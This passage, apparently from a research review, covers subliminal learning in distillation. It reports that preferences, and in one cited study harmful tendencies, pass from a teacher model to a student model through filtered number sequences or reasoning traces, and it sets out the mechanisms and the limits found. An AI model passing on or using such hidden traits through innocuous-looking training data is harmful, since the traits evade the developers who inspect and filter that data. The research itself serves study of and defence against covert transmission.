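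Vo and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only replies made up of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on them. When asked to choose an animal, the student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its replies, while the original model mentioned them in none of 300. They repeated the procedure, with each student producing the numbers for the next, and the tenth student still mentioned owls in 21.1% of its replies.

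Cloud and others also proved a theorem about this, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise. If the teacher and student started from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any text from the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, a training step that reduces this difference changes the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

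Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the two models started from different parameters, they don't share J, and the argument fails. This fits the experiments, where the effect has mostly required models with the same base.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing a teacher model to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction. Training a student on numbers the teacher wrote under that instruction produced a similar shift in the student. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, students no longer picked up the preference. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared.

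A teacher seems to pass on its preference mainly through a small share of the tokens it writes. Two teachers with different preferences would mostly write the same numbers, and *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that their predictions differed at only 12% of the tokens. Training on those tokens alone passed on slightly more of the preference than training on every token. Leaving those tokens out reduced the effect to 14% of its usual size.

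These findings suggest that a student can learn things from text that a reader would not see in it. But they don't show that students acquire a teacher's way of reasoning. The trait that passes from teacher to student is usually a simple preference, although *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that harmful tendencies can also pass, even when the teacher only scores text that the student wrote.

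The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in open models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network instead of all its parameters. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies, up from 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the standard instruction at the start of the prompt, the rate fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank methods such as LoRA, but they treat this as part of how it works, not as a reason to dismiss it.

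R1 and its Qwen and Llama students have different base models, so this mechanism probably explains little of what those students learned. It is more relevant when a developer trains a model on traces from another version of the same model. In that case, a trace can be valid, and even accurately describe how the teacher solved the problem, and still pass on a trait unrelated to the solution.

### The same sentence from a different process

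Matching text is weak evidence that a student reaches answers the way its teacher does. If R1 recalls 17 × 24 and a small student calculates it, both may write the same partial products. The provenance method would probably class the student's lines as teacher sentences, since R1 assigns them high probability, even though only the student used them to get the answer. With probes, Boppana and colleagues could read R1's answer much earlier than its smallest student's on recall questions, which suggests that such cases are common there.

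When a student works differently from its teacher, that also doesn't show that the teacher's trace was false. Some of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models wrote invalid searches even though they had trained on accurate ones. Similarly, we can't infer whether R1 followed the steps it wrote from the students' poor match with its trace lengths, or from the lower variety of steps that Xu and colleagues measured in R1's student. Those results are evidence about the students and their training.

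Style and reasoning are also hard to separate, because for a model that computes partly by writing, learning to write certain steps in a certain order is part of learning to reason. Qwen3-8B picked up R1's tendency to move from one proposal to the next without working out the first. This writing habit determines which calculations the student carries out, and so affects its answers. A habit of checking results would work the same way.

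The habit helps only if the student can carry out the steps. In mathematics it can often calculate the next line from the ones before it. In medicine the steps depend on facts, and a trace that mentions a fact once may not teach it. This would explain why Qwen3-8B learned to write about diagnoses like its teacher while getting more of the details wrong. However, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's step errors also rose on grade-school mathematics, from 6.7% to 11.3%.

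A more direct comparison would test which steps the answers depend on. Researchers could corrupt or resample the same steps in R1 and in one of its students, on problems that neither can solve without writing out its reasoning. If changing the same steps affected both models' answers, that would be much better evidence of a shared way of reasoning than similar wording or attention.
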